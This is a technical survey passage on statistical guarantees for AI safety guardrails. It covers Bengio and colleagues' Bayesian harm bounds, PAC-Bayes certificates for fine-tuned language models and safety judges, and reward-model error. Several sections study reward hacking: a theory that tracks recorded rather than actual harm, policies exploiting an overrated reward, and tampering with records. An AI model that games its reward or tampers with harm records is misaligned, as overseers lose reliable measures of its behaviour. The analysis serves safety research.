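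The theorem doesn't give a value for $N$, and the bound can fail badly before $N$. Suppose the true theory has 5% of the posterior and assigns harm a probability of 50%, while a rival has 90% of the posterior and assigns harm a probability of 3%. Multiplying posterior by harm probability gives 0.025 for the true theory and 0.027 for the rival, so the checker picks the rival and reports 3%. The developer cannot tell from the data that this has happened. Bengio and colleagues note that stronger assumptions about the theories would yield a rate of convergence, but they don't derive one.

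### When the data change

As an agent learns, it acts differently, which changes what it observes. Bengio and colleagues therefore proved a second result without the i.i.d. assumption. In this setting, a theory assigns probabilities to whole sequences of observations, and two theories may make identical predictions. They showed that the posterior weight of the true theory after $t$ observations, $p_t$, is unlikely ever to fall very far.

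1. Let $W_t = 1/p_t$, which is large when the true theory looks implausible. When a new observation $z$ arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies $W_t$ by $m(z)/P_{\tau^*}(z)$. Here $m(z)$ is the probability of $z$ averaged over all theories by their current weights, and $P_{\tau^*}(z)$ is its probability under the true theory.
2. To find the average multiplier, weight each possible $z$ by its true probability $P_{\tau^*}(z)$. This cancels the denominator and leaves the sum of $m(z)$, which is at most 1. So $W_t$ may jump up after a misleading observation, but it doesn't rise on average. Mathematicians call such a process a supermartingale.
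3. Ville's inequality says that a non-negative process of this kind has a probability of at most $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$ times its starting value. If $W_t$ were a share price and the inequality were false, an investor could profit on average by buying at the start and selling at that higher price.
4. Therefore, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the weight $p_t$ never drops below $\delta p_0$, where $p_0$ is the prior weight of the true theory.

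The failure probability $\delta$ covers all time steps together, so a checker can run before every action without correcting for repeated looks at the data.

Two bounds on harm follow. The weak one takes the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability over all theories, and divides it by $\delta p_0$:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \tau^*) \le \frac{\max_{\tau} P(\tau \mid D)\,P(\text{harm} \mid \tau)}{\delta\,p_0}.$$

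The strong bound ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps each one that has at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and those ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm among the theories kept, and it holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ if $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta p_0$.

Both bounds contain $p_0$, the prior weight of the true theory, which nobody can identify. An analyst who overestimates $p_0$ will choose too large an $\alpha$ and may discard the true theory. A better proof would not remove this dependence. Bengio and colleagues construct a case in which the true theory gives the first observation a probability of $\delta$, a rival predicts it with certainty, and the two agree on everything afterwards. With $\delta = 0.05$ and a prior weight of 1%, this observation reduces the true theory's posterior weight to about 0.05%, where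 it stays however much data follows.

### A test with 1,024 hypotheses

Bengio and colleagues tried the bounds on a small simulated problem called the exploding bandit. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten arms. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features, which the agent can see, and a hidden list determines which features add a point to the arm's average reward. Each reward is this average plus random noise with a variance of 1. If a reward exceeds a set limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. Because the limit is roughly the expected average reward of the best arm, the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most likely to cause an explosion.

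There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible hidden lists, and the prior treats them as equally likely, so the analyst knows $p_0$, which is unusual. With $\delta = 0.05$, the weak bound multiplies the largest product by $1{,}024/0.05 = 20{,}480$. Even if the data had identified the true theory almost with certainty, and the chance of harm under that theory were 1 in 100,000, the weak bound would be about 20%.

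The strong bound has no such multiplier, but it requires $\alpha$ to be below 1/20,480. The checker must therefore keep theories with as little as about 1/20,000 of the posterior mass, and one pessimistic theory among them is enough to block an action. At the start it keeps all 1,024 theories. Later, when the true theory has nearly all the mass, a rival drops out only if the odds for the true theory over that rival exceed about 20,000 to 1. Two lists that differ in one feature predict average rewards that differ by 1 on the arms with that feature. Each pull of such an arm adds 0.5, on average, to the natural logarithm of the odds. Since $\ln 20{,}480 \approx 9.9$, it takes about 20 such pulls to dismiss one close rival. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, and only about half the arms have any given feature.

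The experiment ran 10,000 episodes for each of several checkers, including one that averaged harm over the posterior and one that was given the true theory. A checker blocked any arm whose estimated harm exceeded a rejection threshold. With $\alpha$ close to 0, the checker using the strong bound blocked almost every arm, which led to few explosions but little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like the checker that averaged over the posterior, which has no guarantee for the true theory.

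A separate test measured how often the bound held when the agent chose arms at random, without blocking. It held more often than the theorem guarantees, but the guarantee is weak because the guaranteed rate, $1 - 1{,}024\,\alpha$, is negative for any $\alpha$ above about 0.001. The overall rate was also misleadingly high because it came from the less dangerous actions. When an action's true harm probability was 50%, large values of $\alpha$ usually led to an estimate below 50%, and errors on such dangerous actions are the most serious ones for a safety check.

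Even perfect knowledge did not make the agent safe over a whole episode. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 actions is $1 - 0.9^{25}$, or 93%. The agent caused many explosions even with the cheating checker when the rejection threshold was 10%. To keep the total risk below 5% over 25 actions, each action would need a limit of about 0.2%.

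### Rewards that no data can separate

The argument about $p_t$ stops the true theory from fading away, but it doesn't make the false ones fade. Consider a cleaning robot that learns from people tidying rooms. Reward A gives one point for every piece of paper cleared away. Reward B is the same, except that throwing out a handwritten letter costs ten points. None of the rooms in the demonstrations contained a letter or offered a way to reach one. Both rewards therefore give every demonstration the same probability, and Bayes' rule leaves their odds where they started:

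$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)} \cdot \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

When the robot is in a room with one letter, a policy that clears away everything has a policy loss of 0 under A and 10 under B. If the prior odds were 9 to 1 in favour of A, the 95% credible bound on the loss is 10, because A accounts for only 90% of the posterior. If the prior odds were 99 to 1, the bound is 0. A million more demonstrations in rooms without letters would change neither bound. If the owner's true reward is B, the analyst with odds of 99 to 1 gets a false bound every time.

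The strong bound does better here if the analyst chooses $\alpha$ with reward B in mind. Reward B retains 1% of the posterior, so any $\alpha$ below $0.05 \times 0.01 = 0.0005$ keeps it on the list, and the checker blocks the action if losing the letter counts as harm. The i.i.d. result offers no such protection because it requires all theories to predict different observations, which excludes this pair. An assessor could also ask for the most pessimistic prior that the evidence allows, but neither this nor a small $\alpha$ helps if nobody thought of reward B.

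Such ambiguity is normal in reward learning. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) traces the observation to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's 2000 work on inverse reinforcement learning. Joar Skalse and colleagues later worked out how much ambiguity different kinds of data leave, including comparisons between trajectories. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) uses the term "feasible set" for the rewards that remain equally plausible after the learner has seen the feedback.

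Not all of this ambiguity is dangerous. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that even unlimited data on an expert's behaviour cannot distinguish a reward $r$ from

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s') \mid s,a],$$

where $\Phi$ is any bounded function of the state, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $s'$ is the next state. In the original environment, the added terms cancel from one step to the next, apart from $\Phi$ at the starting state. They raise or lower the value of every policy equally, so policy loss stays the same. If the environment responds differently to actions after deployment, the terms no longer cancel, and the two rewards may favour different behaviour.

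Bengio and colleagues describe a more troubling pair of theories. One predicts when harm has occurred, and the other predicts when harm has been recorded. While the recording works, the two make the same predictions and keep their prior odds. Suppose the recording fails and a harmful event is logged as harmless. If the first theory gave this entry a probability of 1% and the second gave it 99%, odds that began at 1 to 1 become 99 to 1 in favour of the second theory, which ignores unrecorded harm.

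For a learned objective, the counterpart of a recording failure is a rater who fails to notice a bad answer. The data then support a reward for answers that raters approve of over a reward for good answers. The strong bound offers a partial defence. With a small enough $\alpha$, the checker very probably keeps both the theory about actual harm and the theory about recorded harm until the first recording failure. If the theory about actual harm also counts tampering with the records as harmful, the checker can block the first attempt to tamper. After a failure, the data no longer come from that theory, so the guarantee lapses.

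### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

All these bounds require the true theory to be among those considered. Bengio and colleagues illustrate what happens when it isn't, using a fair coin and an analyst who considers only two opposite biases. Suppose the analyst gives equal weight to the theories that the coin lands heads 60% of the time and 40% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. A fair coin could easily land heads 5,050 times in 10,000 tosses, which would bring the odds in favour of 60% to about $4 \times 10^{17}$ to 1.

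If tails means harm, the strong bound on the probability of harm is now 40%, while the true probability is 50%. More tosses don't help, because the posterior keeps swinging between near-certainty in one bias and near-certainty in the other.

Bengio and colleagues suggest that one can adapt the i.i.d. result to such cases by replacing the true theory with the closest ones on the list, those with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* gives good mathematical support for this, showing for a wide class of models that the posterior concentrates near the closest theory. But that result doesn't help in the coin example, because the coin's two biases are equally close to the truth. Even when there is a single closest theory, it may predict harm poorly.

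Suppose each observation records whether harm occurred and whether some unrelated, ordinary event occurred, with true probabilities of 1% and 50%. Theory A is right about the ordinary event but puts harm at 0.01%. Theory B is right about harm but puts the ordinary event at 65%. The divergence from the truth is 0.036 for A and 0.047 for B, so with enough data the posterior concentrates on A, which understates the risk of harm by a factor of 100. A theory can be badly wrong about a rare harm and still fit best, because the harm contributes little to the average fit. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) likewise warns that the closest parameter may be neither meaningful nor desirable.

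The width of the posterior is unreliable too. In one example from *Robust Bayesian Inference for Unnormalized Models with Mixed-Domain Data* (2026), the analyst's model had the wrong scale, but its closest parameter value was still the intended one. The nominal 95% credible interval would contain that value in only about 56% of large samples (55% in simulations), because the estimate varied about 2.5 times as much as the posterior implied. *Nonparametric Bayesian analysis of the compound Poisson prior for support boundary recovery* (2018) studies a prior on functions made of flat steps. When the true function is not of that kind, the probability that the credible set contains it can fall to zero as the data grow. Brown and Niekum's overconfident results with $c = 50$ and fallible demonstrators were a milder case of the same problem.

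Jewson notes that in models with finitely many parameters, more data reduce the influence of the prior but generally don't fix misspecification. One common repair is to raise the likelihood to a power below 1, so that each observation counts for less and the posterior is wider. A single power generally can't correct the coverage of every parameter. Even a successful correction only gives an interval with the right coverage for the closest parameter, so theory A above would still understate the harm.

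### Later work on the Bayesian oracle

LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, is developing a predictor called Scientist AI, which would estimate the probability of harm and block dangerous outputs from other systems. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal safety argument for it, which still requires at least one hypothesis to be a correct model of the world. To make this plausible, the paper allows models of any length written in natural language, mathematics or computer code, which could express every known scientific theory.

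This makes it less likely that the truth is missing, but it makes the older bounds very weak. A prior over models of unlimited length has to favour short descriptions, and the 2026 design does so exponentially. If each extra bit halves the weight, a true model that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a prior weight of about $10^{-301}$. For $\delta = 0.05$, the strong bound would then require an $\alpha$ of about $5 \times 10^{-303}$, so in practice the checker could dismiss hardly anything.

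The new theorem avoids this number by answering a different question. It limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R.$$

When randomly initialised predictors are sorted into groups with similar training loss, $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and $C$ is the most by which training can multiply that share. The paper argues that $R$ is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. For example, a mental-health chatbot might harm 100 users through 100 wrongly approved messages each. If 1% of predictors made any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be $10^{-20{,}000}$. But the theorem doesn't assume independence, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can directly compute $C$ or $R$ in practice. Testers could refute the claim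 that $R$ is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find them would not prove it.

The theorem also defines "dangerous" narrowly, by the risk under the ideal Bayesian posterior rather than the risk in the real world. If the posterior assigns too little probability to a real hazard, a predictor that reproduces the posterior perfectly still counts as safe. The argument also requires the combined risk of all approved outputs to stay within a limit, even under the ideal posterior. A developer has to check or assume this separately because, as in the exploding bandit example, many acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one. LawZero describes the paper as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

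Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, addresses the further problem that a prediction can change the probability it describes. If an oracle gives a start-up a 90% chance of success, investors may fund it and make the prediction correct, while a prediction of 10% may scare them off and also prove correct. There is then no single true probability for a bound to exceed. Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities, chosen by a fixed mathematical rule so that the oracle cannot pick the future it predicts. A guardrail would compare the highest probability of harm in the set with the allowed limit.

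All these proposals also need a way to compute or approximate the posterior. Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, points out that estimates can approach the true posterior as computing power grows, without unlimited data. But more computing power would not bring the posterior itself closer to the truth.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested how closely current language models satisfy one property of a real posterior. If a fault has three possible causes, the probability of an alarm should equal the sum, over the causes, of each cause's probability times the probability of an alarm given that cause. Potash asked seven models for these quantities in separate conversations and compared the direct answer with the sum. The average gap was smallest for GPT-6.1 Sol, at 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5, at 1.9. GPT-6.1 Sol was less accurate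 than it was consistent. Measured in log-odds, its average distance from the correct probability was 0.34, about four times its inconsistency of 0.08. Within every model, larger inconsistencies tended to accompany larger errors, so the check can flag doubtful answers when the correct one is unknown. But Potash used only questions whose correct answers lay between 10% and 90%, and a guardrail against severe harm would have to distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.01% one.

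## PAC-Bayes bounds from training data

PAC-Bayes bounds also start from a prior, but they stay valid even if the prior is poor, and a developer can compute them from the same data that trained the model. For large networks, it is hard to get an error-rate bound below 100%.

### Why counting parameters fails

Hoeffding's bound, corrected for choosing among $M$ models, is useless for large networks. Walker and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, apply it to a network whose weights have $M$ possible settings and conclude that it is vacuous. $M$ is finite because a computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, but a network with 4 billion 16-bit weights has $2^{64{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings. With 500,000 training examples, the margin is about 21,000 percentage points. Reducing it to 10 points would take about 2.2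 trillion examples.

Other classical bounds replace the count with a measure of how well the whole class of models can fit arbitrary labels, such as the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension or Rademacher complexity. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that these bounds, too, are often vacuous for language models. Like the count-based bounds, they use a margin that covers every setting of the weights at once, including settings that memorise the training examples, so a network that has learned a simple rule gets the same margin as one that has learned nothing general.

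### Unequal shares of the risk

The term $\ln M$ comes from dividing the permitted failure probability $\delta$ equally among the $M$ models. A developer can instead divide $\delta$ unequally, as follows.

1. Before seeing the data, give each possible model $h$ a weight $P(h)$, with all the weights adding up to at most 1. These weights are the prior.
2. Allow the bound for model $h$ to fail with probability $\delta P(h)$. The chance that any of the bounds fails is then at most $\delta$.
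3. By Hoeffding's inequality, a margin of $t$ on $m$ training examples fails with probability at most $e^{-2mt^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta P(h)$ and solving for $t$ gives

$$t_h = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

If every model has weight $1/M$, this is the old formula. If the prior gave the trained model a weight of 1 in 1,000, the margin is the same as for a choice among 1,000 models, however many models training could have produced. The Kullback–Leibler divergence in McAllester's bound generalises $\ln(1/P(h))$ to a random mixture of models.

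A convenient way to choose the weights is to use a code that gives each model its own string of bits, with no string being the beginning of another. Kraft's inequality then guarantees that weights of $2^{-C}$ for strings of $C$ bits add up to at most 1. For this prior, $\ln(1/P(h))$ is $C \ln 2$, or about 0.69 per bit. The number of parameters no longer appears, so a network with billions of them can have a small margin if a short file is enough to reconstruct it.

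### A prior that nobody has to believe

Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues point out in *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) that "prior" and "posterior" do not have their Bayesian meaning here, because no likelihood links them. In the coin example above, an analyst who left out the true hypothesis got a false bound with near-certainty. A PAC-Bayes bound cannot fail this way because it does not require the analyst to include the true hypothesis.

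Suppose two developers train the same model on 10,000 examples. One developer's code describes the model in 100 bits and the other's in 1,000. At 95% confidence, their margins are 6.0 and 18.7 points. Both bounds are valid, but the second is looser because that developer chose a worse code. If a third developer's code could not express the model, the model's weight would be zero and the margin infinite, so the bound would still be valid but would certify nothing.

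The code must be chosen before training. A developer who wrote it afterward could represent the finished model by the single bit 0 and report a margin of 1.4 points, but that margin would be invalid because the code would depend on the data.

But the prior may depend on data that is not used to compute the bound. Tasdighi and colleagues describe splitting a dataset, using one part to train the prior and the other to compute the bound. This improves the prior but leaves fewer examples for the bound. A pretrained language model can serve as a starting point in the same way. The bound then includes a penalty only for what fine-tuning changed, provided the examples used to compute it were not in the pretraining data.

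### From McAllester to language models

David McAllester published the PAC-Bayes theorem in its now standard form in 1999. It had little practical use for neural networks until 2017, when Dziugaite and Roy produced informative bounds. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues then developed bounds based on compression and applied them to language models in 2024, according to *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026). Those bounds limit a model's error in predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one.

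More recent work has found much shorter descriptions. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi et al., 2026) compresses the training process instead of the weights. A student model generates examples, and a teacher model selects the ones the student will train on. The code records only these selections, which anyone with the student's starting weights and the random seed can use to repeat the training. Each selection takes few bits when the teacher and student make similar predictions. For language models with a billion or more parameters, the code comes to about one bit per parameter, and the resulting bounds tighten as models and datasets grow together.

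Human judgements are far scarcer than pretraining data, which run to billions or trillions of tokens. With a billion-bit description and 100,000 human comparisons, the margin would be about 5,900 percentage points. With so few comparisons, getting an informative bound requires treating the pretrained model as given and describing only a very small change to it.

### A bound for reinforcement learning

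*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gives the first informative bounds of this kind for billion-parameter models trained by reinforcement learning. In its setting, a program scores each answer, for example by checking a mathematics solution or running unit tests on code, so the reward is not a learned objective. However, the theorem allows any fixed, bounded reward function.

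Let $R(h)$ be the average reward that the fine-tuned model $h$ would earn over all prompts, and $\hat R(h)$ its average over $m$ training prompts with $n$ answers to each. For rewards between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every possible $h$ at once,

$$R(h) \ge \hat R(h) - \left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C \ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Here $C$ is the size in bits of the compressed update, which is the change fine-tuning made to the original model. The term $2 \ln C$ accounts for marking where the description ends. The 1 in the first bracket accounts for seeing only some of the prompts, and the $1/\sqrt n$ accounts for seeing only some of the model's possible answers to them.

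The randomness of the answers was an obstacle to the proof. A language model draws each token at random from probabilities that depend on its weights, so every possible update has its own source of randomness. The argument above needs a single random sample that is common to all of them. Zhu and colleagues get one from the Gumbel-max trick, which chooses the token

$$y_t = \arg\max_v \left(\frac{\ell_t^{(v)}}{\tau} + \xi_t^{(v)}\right).$$

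In this formula, $\ell_t^{(v)}$ is the model's score for token $v$, $\tau$ is the sampling temperature, and $\xi_t^{(v)}$ is noise drawn from a Gumbel distribution. This gives each token exactly the probability it had before.

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" a probability of 0.3. At a temperature of 1, their scores can be the logarithms of these probabilities, −0.36 and −1.20. If the noise is 0.1 for "yes" and 1.2 for "no", the totals are −0.26 and 0.00, so the model answers "no". Over many draws, the model answers "yes" 70% of the time. Since the noise distribution is the same for every model, the answer becomes a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the update. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to each possible update, and the prior divides the failure probability among them.

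The size of the update largely determines whether the result is useful. The table gives the penalty at 95% confidence, assuming enough answers per prompt to make $1/\sqrt n$ negligible.

| Size of the update | Penalty with 10,000 prompts | Penalty with 500,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 6.4 points | 0.9 points |
| 1,000 bits | 18.9 points | 2.7 points |
| 10,000 bits | 59.0 points | 8.3 points |
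| 1,000,000 bits | 589 points | 83 points |

With 10,000 prompts, the penalty reaches 100 points for an update of about 28,800 bits, or 3.6 kilobytes. For larger updates, the bound would be vacuous even if the model answered every training prompt correctly. More answers per prompt cannot help much, since they reduce only the $1/\sqrt n$ part. For a 100-bit update, the penalty would be 12.8 points with one answer per prompt and 7.2 with 64.

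### Fitting the update into a kilobyte

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the usual method of efficient fine-tuning, produces updates that are much too large for an informative bound. For each weight matrix, it trains two thin matrices and adds their product to the original weights, which stay fixed. In their summary of *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Zhu and colleagues estimate that an informative bound needs an update more than 500 times smaller than the smallest LoRA update for a model with 4 billion parameters.

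Their solution relies on the theorem placing no conditions on how the developer finds the update. A large model can do the learning as long as a small update can reproduce the result. They started from Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and worked in three stages.

They first trained a teacher by reinforcement learning with an ordinary LoRA update. Next they trained a student to imitate it. The student wrote its own answers, and the teacher's probabilities provided a correction at every token, which is more informative than a single reward at the end. The student's update used TinyLoRA, a method that fixes almost everything in advance. It decomposes each weight matrix into its main components, $U \Sigma V^\top$, and changes the matrix only by adding $U \Sigma A V^\top$, where $A$ is a small matrix of the form

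$$A = v_1 P_1 + v_2 P_2 + \dots + v_{16} P_{16}.$$

The matrices $P_i$ are random but come from a known seed, so anyone can regenerate them. Only the numbers $v_i$ are trainable. The update had 16 of them in each of 249 places, for a total of 3,984 numbers.

In the last stage, Zhu and colleagues rounded each of these numbers to one of five levels and compressed the list. They added 80 bits to state the five levels, and 4 bits because they had tried ten different numbers of levels and kept the best. The finished updates took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, so the largest was just under 1,000 bytes.

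Every stage was necessary. Without the teacher, the bound was 15% lower on average. With the smallest ordinary LoRA update instead of TinyLoRA, the bound was vacuous at every level of rounding. An ordinary LoRA update also failed on a smaller model with 2 billion parameters, where the bound was below the model's accuracy before any training.

The table shows the formula's penalties for the four tasks. The penalties include about 2 points for measuring accuracy on only 4,096 of the training prompts.

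| Task | Training prompts | Size of the update | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 bits | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 bits | 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 bits | 8.3 points |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 bits | 6.0 points |

These agree with the published result that the bounds lie within 6 to 11 points of the fine-tuned students' accuracy. The bounds also exceed the original model's accuracy by 9 to 51 points, so the students had learned something that carries over to new prompts from the same source. Part of what they learned may be formatting. In the general-knowledge and database tasks, a correct answer counted only if the model put it inside the required markers, and a model can learn to do that without learning more about the subject.

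The bounds also assume the prompts are independent, which is doubtful for the database task. Its 2.5 million questions cover only 16,583 databases, about 150 questions for each. If a safety case were about databases the model had never seen, it would be better to count databases than questions. With $m = 16{,}583$, the penalty would be more than 40 points.

### What the certificate covers

The certificate covers the compressed student, not the teacher. The students kept between 84% and 97% of the accuracy of standard LoRA fine-tuning. If a teacher answered 80% of prompts correctly and its student kept 84% of that, the student's accuracy would be 67%, and an 11-point penalty would reduce the certified accuracy to 56%. A developer who deployed the teacher for its higher accuracy would have no certificate for it. The teacher's own penalty would be about 120 times as large, because its update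 was on average almost 15,000 times less compressible and the penalty grows with the square root of the compressed size.

A safety case therefore has to identify the exact model the bound covers, including the rounding. The developer also has to decide whether the certificate is worth the lost accuracy. A held-out test needs no complexity penalty and could be used on the teacher too.

The theorem also takes the reward as given. If the reward came from a reward model, the same calculation would give a lower limit on the average score that model gives on new prompts, so a policy that had learned to exploit the model's errors could have an excellent certificate. Tang and colleagues' PAC-Bayes bounds for training on human feedback also hold for a given reward function, and need a separate term for the difference between that function and the true reward.

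A developer could avoid this by certifying something other than the training reward. In the database task, Zhu and colleagues trained with a penalty for malformed queries but certified plain accuracy. In principle, a developer could train a policy on a reward model and then certify how often people approve of its answers, but people would have to judge those answers. Zhu and colleagues scored 64 answers to each of 4,096 prompts, or 262,144 answers per task. A program can easily score that many, but paying people to do it would be expensive.

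### Safety judges with numerical bounds

The closest existing results for a learned objective are for safety judges, models that decide whether a prompt or an answer is safe. Lamb and colleagues fine-tuned five such judges on four sets of human or expert labels. They intended the judges for monitoring, but a judge becomes a learned objective if a developer trains another model to satisfy it.

They also used TinyLoRA and shortened the description further. In the smallest version for a judge with 8 billion parameters, the update had 32 numbers of 2 bits each, or 64 bits. But each of the 32 layers also stored a 16-bit scale for converting the rounded numbers back, which added 512 bits. Using one scale for all the layers reduced the total from 576 bits to 80. They also replaced the square-root margin with a tighter bound that accounts for how low the training error is.

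The table gives the range over the five judges, all at 95% confidence.

| Set of labels | Labelled examples | Certified limit on error | Test error of the same judge | Test error with ordinary LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36.0–39.5% | 14.3–20.4% | 8.7–11.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 25.8–30.5% | 13.4–20.2% | 8.0–11.6% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 17.8–32.2% | 13.9–28.2% | 10.6–11.8% |
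| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9–22.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 14.0–14.6% |

With 300,567 examples, the certified limit is less than 2 points above the test error. With 792 examples, it is about 20 points above, which is informative but would be too loose for most safety cases. The certified judges also make more mistakes than the ordinary judges in the last column, whose PAC-Bayes bounds were all vacuous. The comparison slightly favours the ordinary judges, because Lamb and colleagues reported the LoRA version with the lowest test error. Even so, on BeaverTails a held-out test would certify all the ordinary judges at an error of about 15%, below the best PAC-Bayes limit.

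Lamb and colleagues' main argument for PAC-Bayes is that it lets a developer train on every label. This matters most when labels are scarce, but that is also when the bound's penalty is largest. Their results are more persuasive as an explanation of why a small change to a capable model generalises. The size of the update predicted how tight the bound was better than the size of the underlying model did.

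The certificates also hold only for answers from the same source as the examples, which for BeaverTails was the model Alpaca-7B. Lamb and colleagues state that a change to the answering model, its system prompt or the mix of user prompts requires a new calculation on new labels. Training a model against the judge changes the answering model, so it requires one too. They also require that the judge's original training data did not depend on the certification sample. They know of no overlap between that training data and their four public benchmarks, but an outside auditor would need the developer's records to rule it out.

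### Reward models trained on preferences

There is a PAC-Bayes bound for reward models trained on pairwise preferences, but apparently no one has published a numerical value for it. In *VRM*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) designed a reward model that imitates how people might evaluate an answer. It infers a probability distribution over the weights to give objectives such as safety and helpfulness for each prompt, and another over features such as coherence for each answer. The score depends on random draws from both distributions.

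The theorem bounds the share of comparisons that the model would get wrong. It uses McAllester's formula with $N$ training comparisons and a divergence $D$, so the margin is about $\sqrt{D/(2N)}$ when $D$ is large. Here $D$ is the sum, over all $N$ comparisons, of the divergences of the inferred distributions from fixed priors. If the average divergence per comparison stays the same, $D$ grows in proportion to $N$, and more data do not shrink the margin.

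Liu and colleagues do not evaluate the formula, but their assumptions indicate how large the margin could be. They give each feature a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the model moves the mean of a single feature by one standard deviation, the divergence is 0.5. If it does this for both answers in every comparison, $D$ equals $N$ and the margin stays near 71 points, whether there are a thousand comparisons or a billion. The bound would be informative only if the inferred features stayed very close to the prior, but then they would carry little information about the answers.

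The formula may also be invalid. McAllester's theorem applies to a single distribution over complete predictors, but the proof for VRM uses a different distribution for each comparison. The proof also includes no penalty for the weights of the networks that infer the features and compute the score, although training fits those weights to the same comparisons. Liu and colleagues conclude that their design has a tighter bound than an ordinary reward model, but they calculate neither bound. Their experiments show higher accuracy on standard tests. GPT-4 produced the preference labels used for training, so even a valid bound would have limited disagreement with GPT-4 rather than with people.

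The theory allows a numerical bound for a preference-trained reward model. A developer could freeze a pretrained model, train a tiny update on the comparisons, compress the update and count the comparisons that the resulting model gets wrong. With 64,000 independent comparisons and a 1,000-bit update, the bound would be 7.4 percentage points above the training error rate. The bound requires the comparisons to be independent, but they often are not. VRM's training data contain four answers to each instruction, which make six possible pairs, and a reward model that misunderstands the instruction may get several of them wrong together. Using one pair per instruction would avoid this problem.

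## Why an accurate objective can still produce a bad policy

A tight bound on a reward model's error rate does not limit policy loss, because training moves the policy away from the answers the bound covers. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so optimizing for high scores tends to select overrated answers, even if they were rare in the data.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images. When the reward for a chart-reading task checked only the format of the answer, training multiplied the reward by 4.7 but accuracy by just 1.1. Across the experiments, answers whose reward had risen during training were especially likely to exploit a flaw in the reward.

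### From average error to policy loss

Let $e(x,y) = |\hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y)|$ be the reward model's error on answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Let $D$ be the distribution of prompts and answers in the reward model's data, and $D_\pi$ the distribution that a policy $\pi$ produces. The average error on the policy's own answers is

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_\pi}[e] = \sum_{x,y} D(x,y)\,\frac{D_\pi(x,y)}{D(x,y)}\,e(x,y) \;\le\; \kappa_\pi\,\mathbb{E}_D[e], \qquad \kappa_\pi = \max_{x,y}\frac{D_\pi(x,y)}{D(x,y)}.$$

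The equality follows from multiplying and dividing by $D$, and the inequality from replacing every ratio with the largest one. If the policy gives some answer 50 times as often as it appears in the data, $\kappa_\pi$ is at least 50. If the data could never have contained an answer the policy gives, $\kappa_\pi$ is infinite. Data cover a policy well when $\kappa_\pi$ is small.

A bound on policy loss takes one more step. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest predicted reward and $\pi^*$ the policy with the highest true reward. Write $\hat V$ and $V$ for a policy's average predicted and true rewards. Then

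$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) = [V(\pi^*) - \hat V(\pi^*)] + [\hat V(\pi^*) - \hat V(\hat\pi)] + [\hat V(\hat\pi) - V(\hat\pi)].$$

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because no policy has a higher predicted reward than $\hat\pi$. The other two are errors on the answers of one policy each, so

$$\text{policy loss} \le (\kappa_{\pi^*} + \kappa_{\hat\pi})\,\mathbb{E}_D[e].$$

The data must therefore cover both the best policy, whose answers the reward model might underrate, and the trained policy, whose answers it might overrate. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for language models, in which a coverage coefficient multiplies the square root of the mean squared error.

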